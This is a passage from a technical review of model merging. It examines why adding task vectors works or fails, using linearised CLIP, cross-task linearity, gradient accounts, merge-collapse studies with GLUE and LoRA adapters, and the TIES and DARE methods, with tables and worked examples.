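where ∇f(x) is the gradient, which lists how sensitive the output for x is to each weight of the base model. The right-hand side is the *linearised* model, or the model's *tangent space*. Its output remains a complicated function of x, but it depends on the weights in a simple way. The effects of several task vectors add up exactly, and the interference on x is the sum of λ_jτ_j · ∇f(x) over the other tasks. Within this approximation, as Liu and colleagues show, two tasks are disentangled exactly when these dot products are zero on each other's inputs.

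Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the explanation on three sizes of CLIP with the usual eight image tasks. They compared ordinary merging with two linearised versions. In one, they took the ordinary task vectors and inserted them into the linearised model. In the other, they fine-tuned the linearised model itself, so that the task vectors suited it. Each cell gives the merged model's average accuracy, followed by its retention relative to experts of the same kind:

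| Model | Base model | Ordinary merge | Ordinary vectors, linearised model | Linearised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4 | 71.4 (76.5%) | 57.1 (81.9%) | 76.5 (85.4%) |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2 | 75.5 (80.0%) | 65.0 (85.2%) | 81.3 (86.0%) |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4 | 85.1 (88.8%) | 75.2 (90.0%) | 88.5 (93.5%) |

Inserting ordinary vectors into the linearised model raised retention, the share of the experts' accuracy that the merged model keeps, but lowered the merged model's accuracy by 10 to 14 points. Both happened because the experts themselves were less accurate in linearised form. Dividing merged accuracy by retention suggests that on ViT-B/32 the ordinary experts averaged about 93% accuracy, and the same experts in linearised form about 70%.

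Fine-tuning the linearised model directly recovered most of the experts' accuracy, reaching roughly 90% by the same calculation, and the tasks stayed well separated. Merging linearised models then beat ordinary merging by 3 to 6 points. Linearised models also did better when Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues subtracted a task.

The advantage depends on how accurate the linearised experts are. For a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on labelled photographs instead of image-text pairs, the linearised merge again kept a larger share of its experts' accuracy, but it scored only 41.8%, against 54.9% for the ordinary merge. Linearised models also typically take two to three times as long to run, and training one needs about twice the memory.

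These results rule out the simple linear explanation. If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, replacing the network with its linearised version would have changed almost nothing, but it lowered the ViT-B/32 experts' scores by about 23 points. The non-linear part of the network also helps the merged model, since the same eight task vectors gave 71.4% in the real network and only 57.1% in the linearised one. Disentanglement doesn't require linearity, because a task vector can change the network's output non-linearly on its own task's inputs as long as it doesn't change the output on other tasks' inputs.

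Linearity alone does not stop tasks from disturbing each other. Linearised experts trained from random weights averaged 27.8%, and their merge scored 3.8%. The effects of the task vectors added up exactly, as they do in any linearised model, but the merge failed because each vector changed the model's outputs on every task's inputs.

The linearised model needs different tasks' inputs to have dissimilar gradients. Fine-tuning it on task 2 changes its output on an input x by a weighted sum of dot products, ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), with one term for each training example x′ of task 2. For a single linear layer, the gradient is essentially the input itself, so each dot product again measures the overlap between inputs. In a deep network, the gradient also depends on how the later layers use the input, so two tasks with similar-looking images can remain separate if the network processes them differently.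 Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for this separation in ViT-B/32 and found that the components the model used to learn a satellite-image task were much stronger on satellite images than on pictures of cars.

### Linearity between experts

If CLIP isn't linear in its weights, it's surprising that adding weights should combine abilities at all. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, offer an explanation based on the features inside the network. Take two experts with a common base model, and mix their weights in the proportions a and 1 − a. At each layer, the features of the mixed model are approximately the same mixture of the two experts' features:

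features(aθ₁ + (1 − a)θ₂) ≈ a · features(θ₁) + (1 − a) · features(θ₂)

They call this *cross-task linearity*. They checked the direction and length of the features in small networks for digits and photographs, in CLIP and in T5. The approximation was close in both respects. Similarity between the two experts can't alone explain this, because their features clearly differed.

For task vectors, the rule implies that adding λτ₁ and λτ₂ to the base model produces features that are roughly the average of those from two other models, one with 2λτ₁ added and one with 2λτ₂. Zhou, Chen and colleagues tested whether such an average is useful. They took features from the ninth block of two edited copies of ViT-B/32, averaged them, and fed the result into the remaining layers of the base model. The averaged features did comparably well on both tasks, whereas features from either copy alone worked for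 only one. The average evidently still contains enough information about each task for later layers to use.

The averaging also explains the interference, because on an input from task 1, half of each averaged feature comes from a model edited for task 2. Cross-task linearity makes that contribution predictable, but it can still be large.

A theorem by Zhou, Chen and colleagues links cross-task linearity to weight disentanglement. It shows that the merged model's output is approximately a sum of separate functions, one for each task vector and one for the base model. Disentanglement also requires each task's function to be zero on other tasks' inputs, which the theorem doesn't establish, so they describe cross-task linearity as a relaxed version of disentanglement.

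The theorem's conditions tighten as tasks are added. If the linearity holds for coefficients up to β, the result for k tasks covers only coefficients up to β/(k + 1). For eight tasks and a coefficient of 0.4, the value used in the same paper's tests of addition and subtraction, β would have to be at least 3.6. The network would then have to behave linearly out to 3.6 times the length of each task vector, well beyond the region where Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found low disentanglement error. The proof also relies on the conjecture that if experts 1 and 2 satisfy the rule, and experts 2 and 3 do too, then so do experts 1 and 3.

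For two experts, another theorem bounds the error of the approximation:

error ≤ ½ · a(1 − a) · M · (distance between the experts)² + higher-order terms

Here M is the largest curvature of the output with respect to the weights. The approximation therefore fails when M is large or the experts are far apart. Doubling that distance quadruples the main part of the bound.

The formula also helps to reconcile this finding with the failure of linearised CLIP. Suppose the output has constant curvature M along the line from the base model to an expert at distance D. Interpolating linearly between the outputs at the two ends gives an error of at most MD²/8. Linearisation instead follows the slope at the base model all the way to the expert, which gives an error of MD²/2, four times as large. A network can therefore be close to linear between experts even though the tangent at the base model predicts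 those experts poorly.

The approximation also depends on pre-training. In a small image network, it improved with more pre-training epochs (passes through the data). In another experiment, it improved when the fine-tuning data resembled the pre-training data, while the similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference. That experiment measured how well features add, not how much the tasks disturb each other.

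Zhou, Chen and colleagues did little testing on large language models. The measurements by Zhu, Li and Cai, described earlier, suggest that additivity in these models depends on which two vectors are added.

### Task vectors as gradients

The other account of why addition works is that it approximates joint training. When each expert takes a single step of gradient descent on all of its data, adding the task vectors gives exactly one step of joint training. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a general explanation of task arithmetic.

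Under this equality, τ_j is a scaled gradient, so adding a small multiple of it changes task 1's loss by an amount proportional to the dot product of the two tasks' gradients. If the vectors are perpendicular, task 1's loss doesn't change to first order, and if they point in opposing directions, it rises. Perpendicular updates can still interfere when they are large. In the earlier example, Δ₂ moved the output sideways relative to the direction that reduced task 1's loss, which barely raises the loss when the move is tiny but does real harm when it is large.

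After the first step, merging and joint training separate. Let g_t be the gradient and H_t the curvature of task t's loss at the base model. Expanding two steps of each procedure, with step size η for the experts and λη for joint training, gives

merged weights − joint weights ≈ λη² [ΣH_t g_t − λ(ΣH_t)(Σg_t)]

The product (ΣH_t)(Σg_t) contains terms such as H₁g₂, which describe how a step for task 2 changes the gradient of task 1. Only joint training takes these effects into account. For the average of two experts, the difference simplifies to

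(η²/4)(H₁ − H₂)(g₁ − g₂)

so it vanishes if the tasks have the same gradient or the same curvature, and otherwise generally doesn't. Crisostomi describes the same problem geometrically: non-linear fine-tuning introduces curvature that warps the directions in which tasks would otherwise stay separate.

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues also give an upper bound on the second-order error for feed-forward networks. The bound contains the factor T · |λT − 1|, which is not a reliable guide to how the loss grows with the number of tasks. The factor is zero at λ = 1/T, which would mean that averaging the experts matches joint training to second order, and the two-expert formula above contradicts that. The factor follows from the usual inequalities only when λ is at least 1, and merges of many tasks normally use smaller values. Even a correct upper bound would only limit the error, without showing that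 real merges come close to that limit.

In experiments on seven image benchmarks, merging experts trained for one epoch worked about as well as merging fully trained ones, although longer training improved performance on the individual tasks. The first epoch generally contributed the largest share of the total gradient, and the gradients of the first five epochs all had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. The direction an expert takes early in training therefore accounts for much of its performance after merging.

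The exact result covers much less than one epoch of ordinary training, which takes many steps on small batches, usually with an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, for example, trained each of their experts for 2,000 such steps with the AdamW optimiser. The gradient account is an analogy for experts like these, plausible because successive gradients are similar.

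The account predicts that experts should combine better if they return to a common starting point more often. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues cite earlier work that tested this by fine-tuning experts briefly, merging them, using the result as the next base model, and repeating. With the total amount of fine-tuning held fixed, more frequent merging consistently improved performance across the tasks. Each merge lets the next round of fine-tuning adjust to the weight changes from the other tasks, which a single merge at the end does not allow.

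## Does failure depend on how many tasks are merged or on which ones?

Merges of the same number of tasks can give very different results. Some merges of eight tasks lose very little performance, while others lose most of their performance on a task. A few merges of just two experts score far below the base model. The estimate for random directions does not account for this variation, because it is based on every added task bringing the same amount of interference, so that only the number of tasks matters.

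### Eight tasks at a time

In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the number of tasks at eight and varied the tasks, models and merging methods. They fine-tuned each of eight language models from the Llama, Qwen and T5 families separately on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, then merged the eight resulting versions of each model using five methods. They also drew 25 random groups of eight from a public collection of LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B and merged each group using three methods.

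Only one of the 25 adapter groups kept every task within 10% of its expert's score. In about two thirds of the groups, the worst task lost more than 30%. Every group had eight adapters, so the number of tasks can't explain the differences between them.

Cao and colleagues then tested whether the losses differed between tasks, and between merging methods, by more than chance would explain. On GLUE, the differences between tasks were significant (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁶), but those between methods weren't (p = 0.575). The pattern was the same for the adapter groups, with p-values of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for tasks and 0.987 for methods.

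The accuracies for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, help explain these figures. DARE, the method in the last column, deletes random entries of each task vector and enlarges the rest to compensate.

| GLUE task | Expert | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 96.0 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Entailment, small set (RTE) | 89.9 | 87.4 | 89.5 | 47.7 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 86.1 | 82.9 | 62.2 | 0.0 |
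| Entailment, large set (MNLI) | 90.8 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 27.0 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 95.3 | 88.1 | 64.4 | 50.5 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 88.0 | 74.0 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Pronouns (WNLI) | 78.9 | 22.5 | 16.9 | 43.7 |

Under task arithmetic, most tasks lose little, but two lose a great deal. WNLI alone accounts for 52% of the total loss. The average loss is 17.0% across all tasks and 9.3% when WNLI is excluded from the average.

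The WNLI scores are somewhat suspect. They are all whole multiples of 1/71, so the test apparently had only 71 questions. The merged model got 22.5% right, although guessing between the two possible answers would get about half. This suggests it was systematically wrong, rather than guessing because it had forgotten the task. GLUE's creators warned that some sentences in WNLI's development set also occur in the training set with the opposite answer, so a model that memorises its training examples gets them wrong. The merged model may still remember the training sentences but have lost the reasoning that let the expert answer correctly despite having seen them with the opposite answer.

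The loss on duplicate questions looks more like an ordinary failure. All five methods scored exactly 63.2%, about the share of non-duplicate pairs in that data set, so each merged model was probably answering "not a duplicate" every time.

The claim that the merging method doesn't matter is too strong. Averaged over the eight models, DARE lost 42% of the experts' accuracy, while the other four methods lost 21 to 24%. That gap is hard to reconcile with a p-value of 0.575. The table also shows TIES about 20 points behind task arithmetic on three tasks. The results do support the narrower conclusion that none of the five methods prevented failure on the two worst tasks.

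To find out what makes a task merge badly, Cao and colleagues compared the experts' *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it reads an input. They gave the same inputs, five from each task, to every expert and measured how far apart the experts' last-layer hidden states were. Then they merged all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B experts. Pairs with more distant hidden states lost significantly more under every method except DARE. Four measures computed from the weights, including cosine similarity, showed no significant relationship with the loss. (Their theorem about these distances belongs with the other proofs of a limit, in a later section.)

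WNLI could also produce much of this correlation, because its expert was the most distant from nearly all the others and it appears in seven of the 28 pairs. The adapter groups provide a separate check, with mixed results. In each of three groups that Cao and colleagues examined, average distance from the other experts correlated with loss. In one of those groups, though, two adapters close to the rest lost 30% and 40% under plain averaging, while a more distant one lost 9%.

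In the most direct test, Cao and colleagues started with a group of eight adapters, one of which lost 70.8% of its score under TIES. They replaced that adapter with one whose hidden states were closer to the rest, keeping the group at eight, and the worst loss in the group fell to 17.8% in one version and 19.1% in another. They did not test a randomly chosen replacement, which might also have done better than the original adapter.

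### When two experts are too many

Cao and colleagues measured how far merged models fell below the experts. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, looked for a worse failure, where the merged model falls below the base model. They called a merge destructive if its average on six general tests was more than 10 points below the base model's, or if it had become very bad at predicting ordinary text. Seven of the 22 merges were destructive. The other 15 were harmless, scoring no more than about a point below the base model.

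All seven destructive merges combined just two experts, while merges of three, six and eight were harmless. The merge that Lee and colleagues studied most closely combined the maths and code versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Model | Six general tests | School maths | Competition maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.0 | 83.8 | 38.2 | 56.7 |
| Maths expert | 61.5 | 83.8 | 53.6 | 34.1 |
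| Code expert | 64.8 | 82.4 | 41.4 | 59.8 |
| Merge of the two | 49.5 | 23.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| Merge repaired with PRISM | 67.8 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 |

Both experts solved over 80% of the school maths problems, but the merge solved 23%, even though it included only about a quarter of each task vector. Lee and colleagues average the task vectors and then multiply the average by a coefficient c, which they set to 1/K for K experts. With c = 1, which gives the ordinary average, the merge scored 28.8 on the general tests and solved no maths or programming problems.

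To predict such failures, they define interference as the variance of the task vectors at each weight. If the K experts change a weight by amounts with mean square P and mean m, then

I = P − m²

In the three-weight model from the start of this report, the two tasks change the third weight by 0.5 and −0.5, which gives a variance of 0.25. They change the first weight by 1 and 0, which also gives a variance of 0.25. The measure therefore gives the same score to a direct conflict and to a change that only one expert made.

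The step from variance to a prediction uses a simple model of noise. Suppose that each expert's change to a weight is a shared signal plus independent noise of variance v. Averaging K experts leaves the signal intact and cuts the variance of the noise to v/K, because independent errors partly cancel. The typical size of the remaining noise is √(v/K), and multiplying the average by c multiplies the noise by c. With the measured variance I in place of v, the predicted disturbance is

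score = c √(I/K)

Anyone with the weights can compute the score before merging, in a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

Lee and colleagues set the score's threshold at 0.0019 after measuring nine merges. Across all 22 merges, the score exceeded it for five of the seven destructive merges and none of the 15 harmless ones. They also made 14 predictions before evaluating the merges, and 12 were right. Predicting "harmless" every time would have got nine right, so the score added information. But the evidence is less varied than the number of merges suggests, because all four public pairs above the threshold include a Qwen2.5 code expert (the 7B version in three and the 1.5B version in one). The 28 other public pairs without a code expert all scored below half the threshold.

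One of the two destructive merges that the score missed combined the Qwen code expert with its own instruction-tuned version. Those two task vectors are nearly the same, so their variance is low, yet the merge scored 39.3 against the base model's 68.1. Disagreement between the experts can't have caused that drop. A simpler statistic, the overall size of the updates, separated all 22 merges correctly. These experts' weights were far from the base model's, and weights partway between them were evidently worse than those at either end. Lee and colleagues also merged only the feed-forward layers and left the attention layers at their base values, which may have added to the damage.

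An experiment in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) points to the same cause. Zhu ran each prompt through the base model alone, with vector A, with vector B, and with both. If the two vectors' effects added up, the merged model's hidden states would equal A's plus B's minus the base model's. Zhu measured how much the actual hidden states differed from that sum and subtracted the difference as the merged model ran. In collapsed merges of a small model, this left the score unchanged, and in a model with 7 billion weights it recovered at most 4% of the lost score. The vectors' separate effects, added together, were enough to break the model.

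This is still interference in the broad sense, since B's vector changes what the model does on A's inputs. But two large vectors are enough to cause the damage, even if they don't interact in any complicated way. The larger-scale result is the weaker of the two, because only one of its three training runs met Zhu's criterion for collapse.

### Why averaging more experts can look safe

The formula for the score also explains how merges of eight could be harmless when merges of two were not. At c = 1, going from two experts to eight halves the noise. Lee and colleagues also lower c from 1/2 to 1/8, so the predicted disturbance falls to an eighth of its value with two experts if the variance stays the same.

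One experiment merged two to eight experts, all trained with the same recipe. The merge of two scored 68.7 and the merge of eight scored 68.0, compared with 68.1 for the base model. But the merge of eight adds only 1/64 of each task vector, and an update that small can hardly harm the base model or pass on an expert's skill. The result therefore shows that the base model's abilities survived, but not that the eight tasks fit together.

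In the notation of task arithmetic, where λ multiplies the plain sum, c equals λK and the score becomes λ√(K · I). At a fixed λ, the disturbance grows with the square root of the number of experts. The number of tasks therefore matters, but averaging hides its effect by shrinking every task's contribution. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports that in task arithmetic with untuned coefficients, experts from ordinary supervised fine-tuning interfered strongly in pairs, and the interference compounded when a third was added.

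Calling the variance "noise" also obscures the loss of individual experts' skills, because this model counts anything only one expert learned as noise. As in the earlier calculation with shared and private parts, each expert's own skill shrinks faster than the disturbance does.

Lee and colleagues' repair, PRISM, takes the same idea further. It averages the task vectors and then, for each layer, sets a threshold of

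σ √(2 log n)

where σ is the square root of the layer's average variance and n is its number of weights. This is roughly the largest value that pure noise would produce among n weights. For a layer with 100 million weights it is about 6σ. PRISM sets every smaller entry of the average to zero and moves the larger ones towards zero by the same amount. If fewer than 0.1% of the entries would survive, it lowers the threshold until 0.1% do.

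On the maths and code merge, PRISM raised the general score from 49.5 to 67.8 by discarding nearly all of the merged update. The repaired update changed 0.1% of the weights that the merge covered and was 2.2% as long as the plain average. Multiplying the plain average by 0.022, with no other processing, gave a general score of 68.1. In the table above, the repaired merge scores below the unmodified base model in every column, and 23 points below the maths expert on competition maths.

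PRISM did better on a different programming test, where the repaired merge scored 65.9, the base model 62.8 and the shrunken average 62.2. The entries it keeps may therefore carry some skill, though a three-point gap on a test of this kind is about five problems. PRISM also leaves the average unchanged when little of the variance comes from opposing signs. Both destructive merges that the score had missed met this condition, so PRISM repaired neither.

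### Training that helps the expert and harms the merge

If large updates break merges, longer training should make merges worse even when the number and choice of tasks stay the same. Lee and colleagues tested this by training two experts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, continuing its pre-training on Japanese web pages for one and on biomedical abstracts for the other. After each expert had trained on a billion words or word-pieces, the merged model scored 55.4, close to the base model's 56.1. They then trained both experts on about another billion at five times the learning rate. Each expert got better at predicting text in its own field, but the merged model's score fell to 35.8, as the interference score had predicted.

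Ordinary fine-tuning shows a milder version of the same effect. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, trained image and text experts for anywhere from 2 to 2,048 steps, then merged experts that had trained for equally long. The image experts reached 88.4% accuracy after 256 steps and 90.0% after 2,048. Most merges peaked much earlier:

| Experts | Merging method | Merge after 2,048 steps | Best merge | Steps at best |
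|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, full fine-tuning, 8 tasks | Task arithmetic | 69.8 | 72.7 | 256 |
| | TIES | 73.8 | 75.8 | 256 |
| ViT-B/32, LoRA, 8 tasks | Task arithmetic | 61.1 | 67.0 | 128 |
| | TIES | 50.7 | 66.9 | 128 |
| T5-base, full fine-tuning, 7 tasks | Task arithmetic | 70.1 | 73.7 | 256 |
| | TIES | 72.2 | 75.7 | 256 |

TIES scored 16 points lower when the LoRA experts were trained too long, a much larger difference than the usual gap between merging methods. Many published comparisons used experts trained for about 2,000 steps, so some of the losses they report probably come from how long the experts were trained and not from merging. Only plain averaging of fully fine-tuned experts didn't get worse with longer training, but it was also the weakest method.

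Horoi and colleagues attribute the decline to memorisation. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the training images accounted for over half of the remaining loss, so late training mostly concerned those images. To measure memorisation, they trained 40 models per data set, left out different images each time, and compared the confidence of models that had trained on an image with that of models that hadn't. The difference rose from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048 for hard images, but never exceeded 0.01 for easy ones. Merging undid much of this late learning, since over half of the images that experts classified correctly and merged models got wrong were among the hardest 30%.

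Removing the hard images from training made the merges worse. The model evidently learns something useful from them before it starts to memorise them. Stopping each expert's training when its validation accuracy levelled off worked better. On T5-base, this raised task arithmetic to 75.0% and TIES to 77.0%, above the best result from training every expert for the same number of steps.

Each expert can also be trained not to interfere with other tasks. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) describes a method that uses unlabelled inputs to adjust an expert before merging. The expert must keep its own predictions on its own task and match the base model's predictions on the other tasks, which is nearly the definition of weight disentanglement. The adjustment improved merges of CLIP, Llama and Gemma experts, but whoever trains an expert needs sample inputs from the tasks whose experts it will be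 merged with.

### What the base model already knew

Some experts merge badly even when they were trained the same way as the others. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) gave each LoRA adapter a *mergeability* score, its average performance after merging with random sets of other adapters. In one experiment, each adapter held a single fact. They took 824 trivia questions that a 3-billion-weight Llama model got wrong and trained a separate adapter for each question on the relevant Wikipedia page. The adapter corrected the answer for 639 of the questions.

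Facts survived merging best when the base model already gave the right answer almost as much probability as its top wrong answer. Merging dilutes each update, but a diluted update can still close a small gap. Similarly, among 81 adapters trained on whole tasks, each at least 99% accurate alone, those for tasks the base model already did fairly well kept more of their accuracy. This second result is partly an artifact of the measure, because a merge that erased everything the adapters learned would still match the base model's score, which is higher on those tasks. The trivia experiment avoids this problem because the base model got every question wrong.

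Rahamim and colleagues also tested whether it matters which other adapters an adapter is merged with. They merged adapters for the most mergeable facts with groups of other adapters, ranging from the least mergeable to the most. These facts survived about equally well in every group, which suggests that mergeability depends mainly on the adapter itself. But the test covered only the most robust adapters, and fragile ones might be more sensitive to what they are merged with.

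This fits the GLUE results. Cao and colleagues describe failure as incompatibility between tasks, but the WNLI expert was distant from almost every other expert and failed under every method. A task like that is a poor candidate for any merge. As a remedy, Rahamim and colleagues tried giving more weight to tasks the base model did badly. In a merge of four adapters, the merged model kept more of the skill on the two weak tasks and lost little or nothing on the two strong ones.

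### Supervised and reinforcement-trained experts

The training method also affects the size of an expert's update. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a given answer, and every example changes the weights. In the reinforcement-learning methods common for language models, the model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that scored above the average for that problem.

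*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), the paper behind an approach called Parallel-RL, uses this difference to explain why separately trained reinforcement-learning experts combine more easily. Let sᵢ be the direction in weight space that would make attempt i more likely, and Aᵢ its score minus the group's average. The update is proportional to the sum of Aᵢsᵢ. Split each sᵢ into the group's mean direction s̄ and a remainder δᵢ. The Aᵢ add up to zero, so the s̄ terms cancel:

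ΣAᵢsᵢ = s̄ · ΣAᵢ + ΣAᵢδᵢ = ΣAᵢδᵢ

In reinforcement learning, anything common to all the attempts, such as general style or format, cancels out, so only the differences between better and worse attempts change the weights. Supervised training has no such cancellation, and its interference grows with the full size of the updates. The paper's measurements are consistent with this, showing smaller update directions and less similarity between tasks under reinforcement learning.

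The formula also implies that reinforcement learning slows down by itself. Once the model solves a problem on every attempt, all the Aᵢ are zero and the problem no longer changes the weights. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) makes this argument and reports measurements that support it. The length of the updates and the strength of the conflict between tasks both grew more slowly than under supervised training. Supervised training kept making updates of similar size even after the model had converged, and Horoi and colleagues found that phase harmful.

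Experts trained with reinforcement learning can still lose skills when their weights are averaged. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) found that their task vectors are sparse and that many weights were changed by only one expert. Adding those changes did almost no harm to other tasks, but averaging K experts shrinks each change to 1/K of its size. The number of tasks therefore matters here because of the averaging, and a method that keeps these changes at full strength avoids the loss.

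### The prompt changes the result

Whether a merge seems to have failed also depends on the prompts used to test it. Zhu and colleagues compared a merge of code and safety vectors with a merge of code and maths vectors, after scaling all the vectors to the same length. Their measure of non-additive change, described earlier, is the share of the change in output that the vectors' separate effects didn't predict. On code prompts, this share was 6.0 points higher for the code and safety merge, while on maths prompts the two merges differed by only 0.1 points. The measure covers only the first word-piece of the answer, and a check over longer answers found a small difference of 1.9 points on maths prompts.

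The format of the prompt had an even larger effect. Zhu and colleagues tested the merges on the same 60 public code problems in three formats. The difference between the merges was 6.9 points with the bare problem text, 0.3 points with the instruction template used to train the adapters, and 12.5 points with a chat template not used in their training. The researchers had predicted that the difference would shrink with the chat template too.

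Zhu's companion study found that interference between two task vectors persisted in the training template, even though the ratio used to measure it fell. That ratio is the non-additive change divided by the total change from the base model. The adapters responded much more strongly in the training template, which raised the total change about thirteenfold, while the non-additive change stayed roughly the same size. With six task vectors instead of two, the non-additive change grew 111-fold, and the ratio in the training template rose from 0.003 to 0.82.

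A good benchmark score in the training template is therefore weak evidence of how a merge will do on other prompts. Zhu and colleagues recommend also testing a merge on plain prompts of the kind its users will send. But their measure can't replace a benchmark. On two sets of programming problems, the corresponding differences in the share of working programs were +4.1 and −0.1 percentage points, with margins of error too wide to show either harm or safety. In Zhu's tests of collapsed merges, four merging methods had almost the same ratio even though their scores were far apart.

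## Does resolving sign conflicts let more tasks be merged?

If adding task vectors causes most of the loss, a better way of combining them might let more tasks be merged into one model. The best-known method is TIES, which Yadav and colleagues designed to resolve sign conflicts. In a sign conflict, two task vectors change the same weight in opposite directions, as tasks A and B did with the third weight of the toy model. Another method, DARE, appeared later in 2023.

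### TIES on four weights

Yadav and colleagues attribute interference to two effects of averaging. A change that one expert needs shrinks when the other experts hardly moved that weight, and changes with opposite signs cancel. TIES has three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the 20% of entries with the largest magnitude and set the others to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the trimmed entries of all the experts. The sign of the total is the elected sign, so one large change can outvote two small ones.
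3. **Merge.** For each weight, average only the non-zero entries that have the elected sign.

The merged model is the base model plus λ times the result. On eleven tasks, experts trimmed to the largest 20% of their weight changes scored about as well as untrimmed ones.

This example merges three invented tasks in a model with four weights. It keeps each task's two largest changes, since 20% of four is less than one.

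| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 4 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Task B | 2 | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| Task C | −1 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| A after trimming | 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| B after trimming | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| C after trimming | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of trimmed entries | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| TIES result | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Plain average | 1.7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

On weight 2, only C made a large change. TIES keeps all of it, while the plain average keeps a third. On weight 3, A and B changed the weight in opposite directions. B's change of 5 is larger than A's change of −3, so TIES discards A's, even though it was the second-largest change that A made. With λ = 1, the merged weight ends up 8 away from A's value, compared with 4 under the plain average. If task A depends heavily on weight 3, TIES hurts it more than averaging does.

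When tasks' updates to a weight have opposite signs, TIES keeps one sign and discards the updates with the other. The merged update still affects every input, including those of tasks whose updates were discarded, so TIES doesn't produce weight disentanglement.

### Why random deletion leaves the average unchanged

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, introduced DARE, short for "drop and rescale". DARE sets each entry δ of a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the surviving entries by 1/(1 − p). The expected value of an entry is then

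p · 0 + (1 − p) · δ/(1 − p) = δ

A linear layer multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products, so its expected output stays the same when the expected weights do. With a drop rate of p = 0.9, nine in ten entries become zero and the rest become ten times as large.

A single random draw can still miss the average. The variance that DARE adds to an entry is δ²p/(1 − p). If an output is the sum of n products of equal size and sign, the typical error relative to that output is

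√(p / ((1 − p)n))

For n = 4,096, this is about 5% at p = 0.9 and 16% at p = 0.99. The error shrinks as layers get wider, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that larger models tolerate a higher p. Yu's team deleted 90% of the changes in several fine-tuned language models without much loss, and 99% in a model with 70 billion weights. Without rescaling, deleting just 30 or 40% made the models noticeably worse.

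DARE multiplies the expected squared length of a task vector by 1/(1 − p), so at p = 0.9 the vector becomes about 3.2 times as long. Yu and colleagues found that this does no harm when the weight changes are small, as in supervised fine-tuning, where they were usually less than 0.002. DARE no longer worked after continued pre-training, where changes reached about 0.03.

They expected DARE to reduce interference in merges because two thinned task vectors seldom change the same weight. At p = 0.9, both vectors keep a given weight only 1% of the time, so nearly all sign conflicts disappear. But the expected sum of the thinned vectors equals the sum of the original vectors, so in a linear layer each input receives the same interference on average, plus random noise. Similarly, in the experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier, each expert could change only its own eighth of the weights.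 These experts had no sign conflicts, but they merged no better than ordinary ones.

The merges that Yu and colleagues report don't show how much DARE contributes. They combined up to three language models with 13 billion weights, specialised in following instructions, mathematics and code. Merging the instruction and mathematics experts scored 3.18% higher on school maths than the mathematics expert alone, and merging the instruction and code experts scored 19.57% higher on a programming test than the code expert alone. Measuring DARE's effect would require comparing each merge with the same merge made without DARE. Yu and colleagues note that simple averaging already gave satisfactory results for these language models.

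### The case for TIES in 2023

Yadav and colleagues first showed that conflicts are common. They trimmed the task vectors of eleven experts to the largest 20% of entries and counted the entries that had opposite signs in at least two vectors. Conflicts occurred with just two experts, and the share of entries in conflict rose steadily as the number of experts increased to eleven.

Chance alone would produce such a rise. If each expert kept a random 20% of its entries with random signs, the share of weights in conflict among T experts would be

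1 − 2(0.9)^T + (0.8)^T

which is 2% for two experts and 46% for eleven. The curve therefore shows that conflicts accumulate, but it doesn't show that the tasks make incompatible demands.

TIES did beat task arithmetic in all five settings where the researchers tuned both methods on validation data. The last column gives the share of the gap between task arithmetic and joint training that TIES closed:

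| Model | Tasks | Task arithmetic | TIES | Joint training | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 8 | 70.1 | 73.6 | 88.9 | 19% |
| ViT-L/14 | 8 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 93.5 | 17% |
| T5-base | 7 | 73.2 | 73.9 | 83.6 | 7% |
| T5-large | 7 | 73.3 | 76.9 | 88.1 | 24% |
| T0-3B with (IA)³ | 11 | 63.9 | 66.4 | 73.1 | 27% |

The gains were larger on held-out tasks. The merged T5-large model scored 40.4% on six tasks that none of its experts had been trained on, compared with 32.3% for task arithmetic and 27.6% for the base model.

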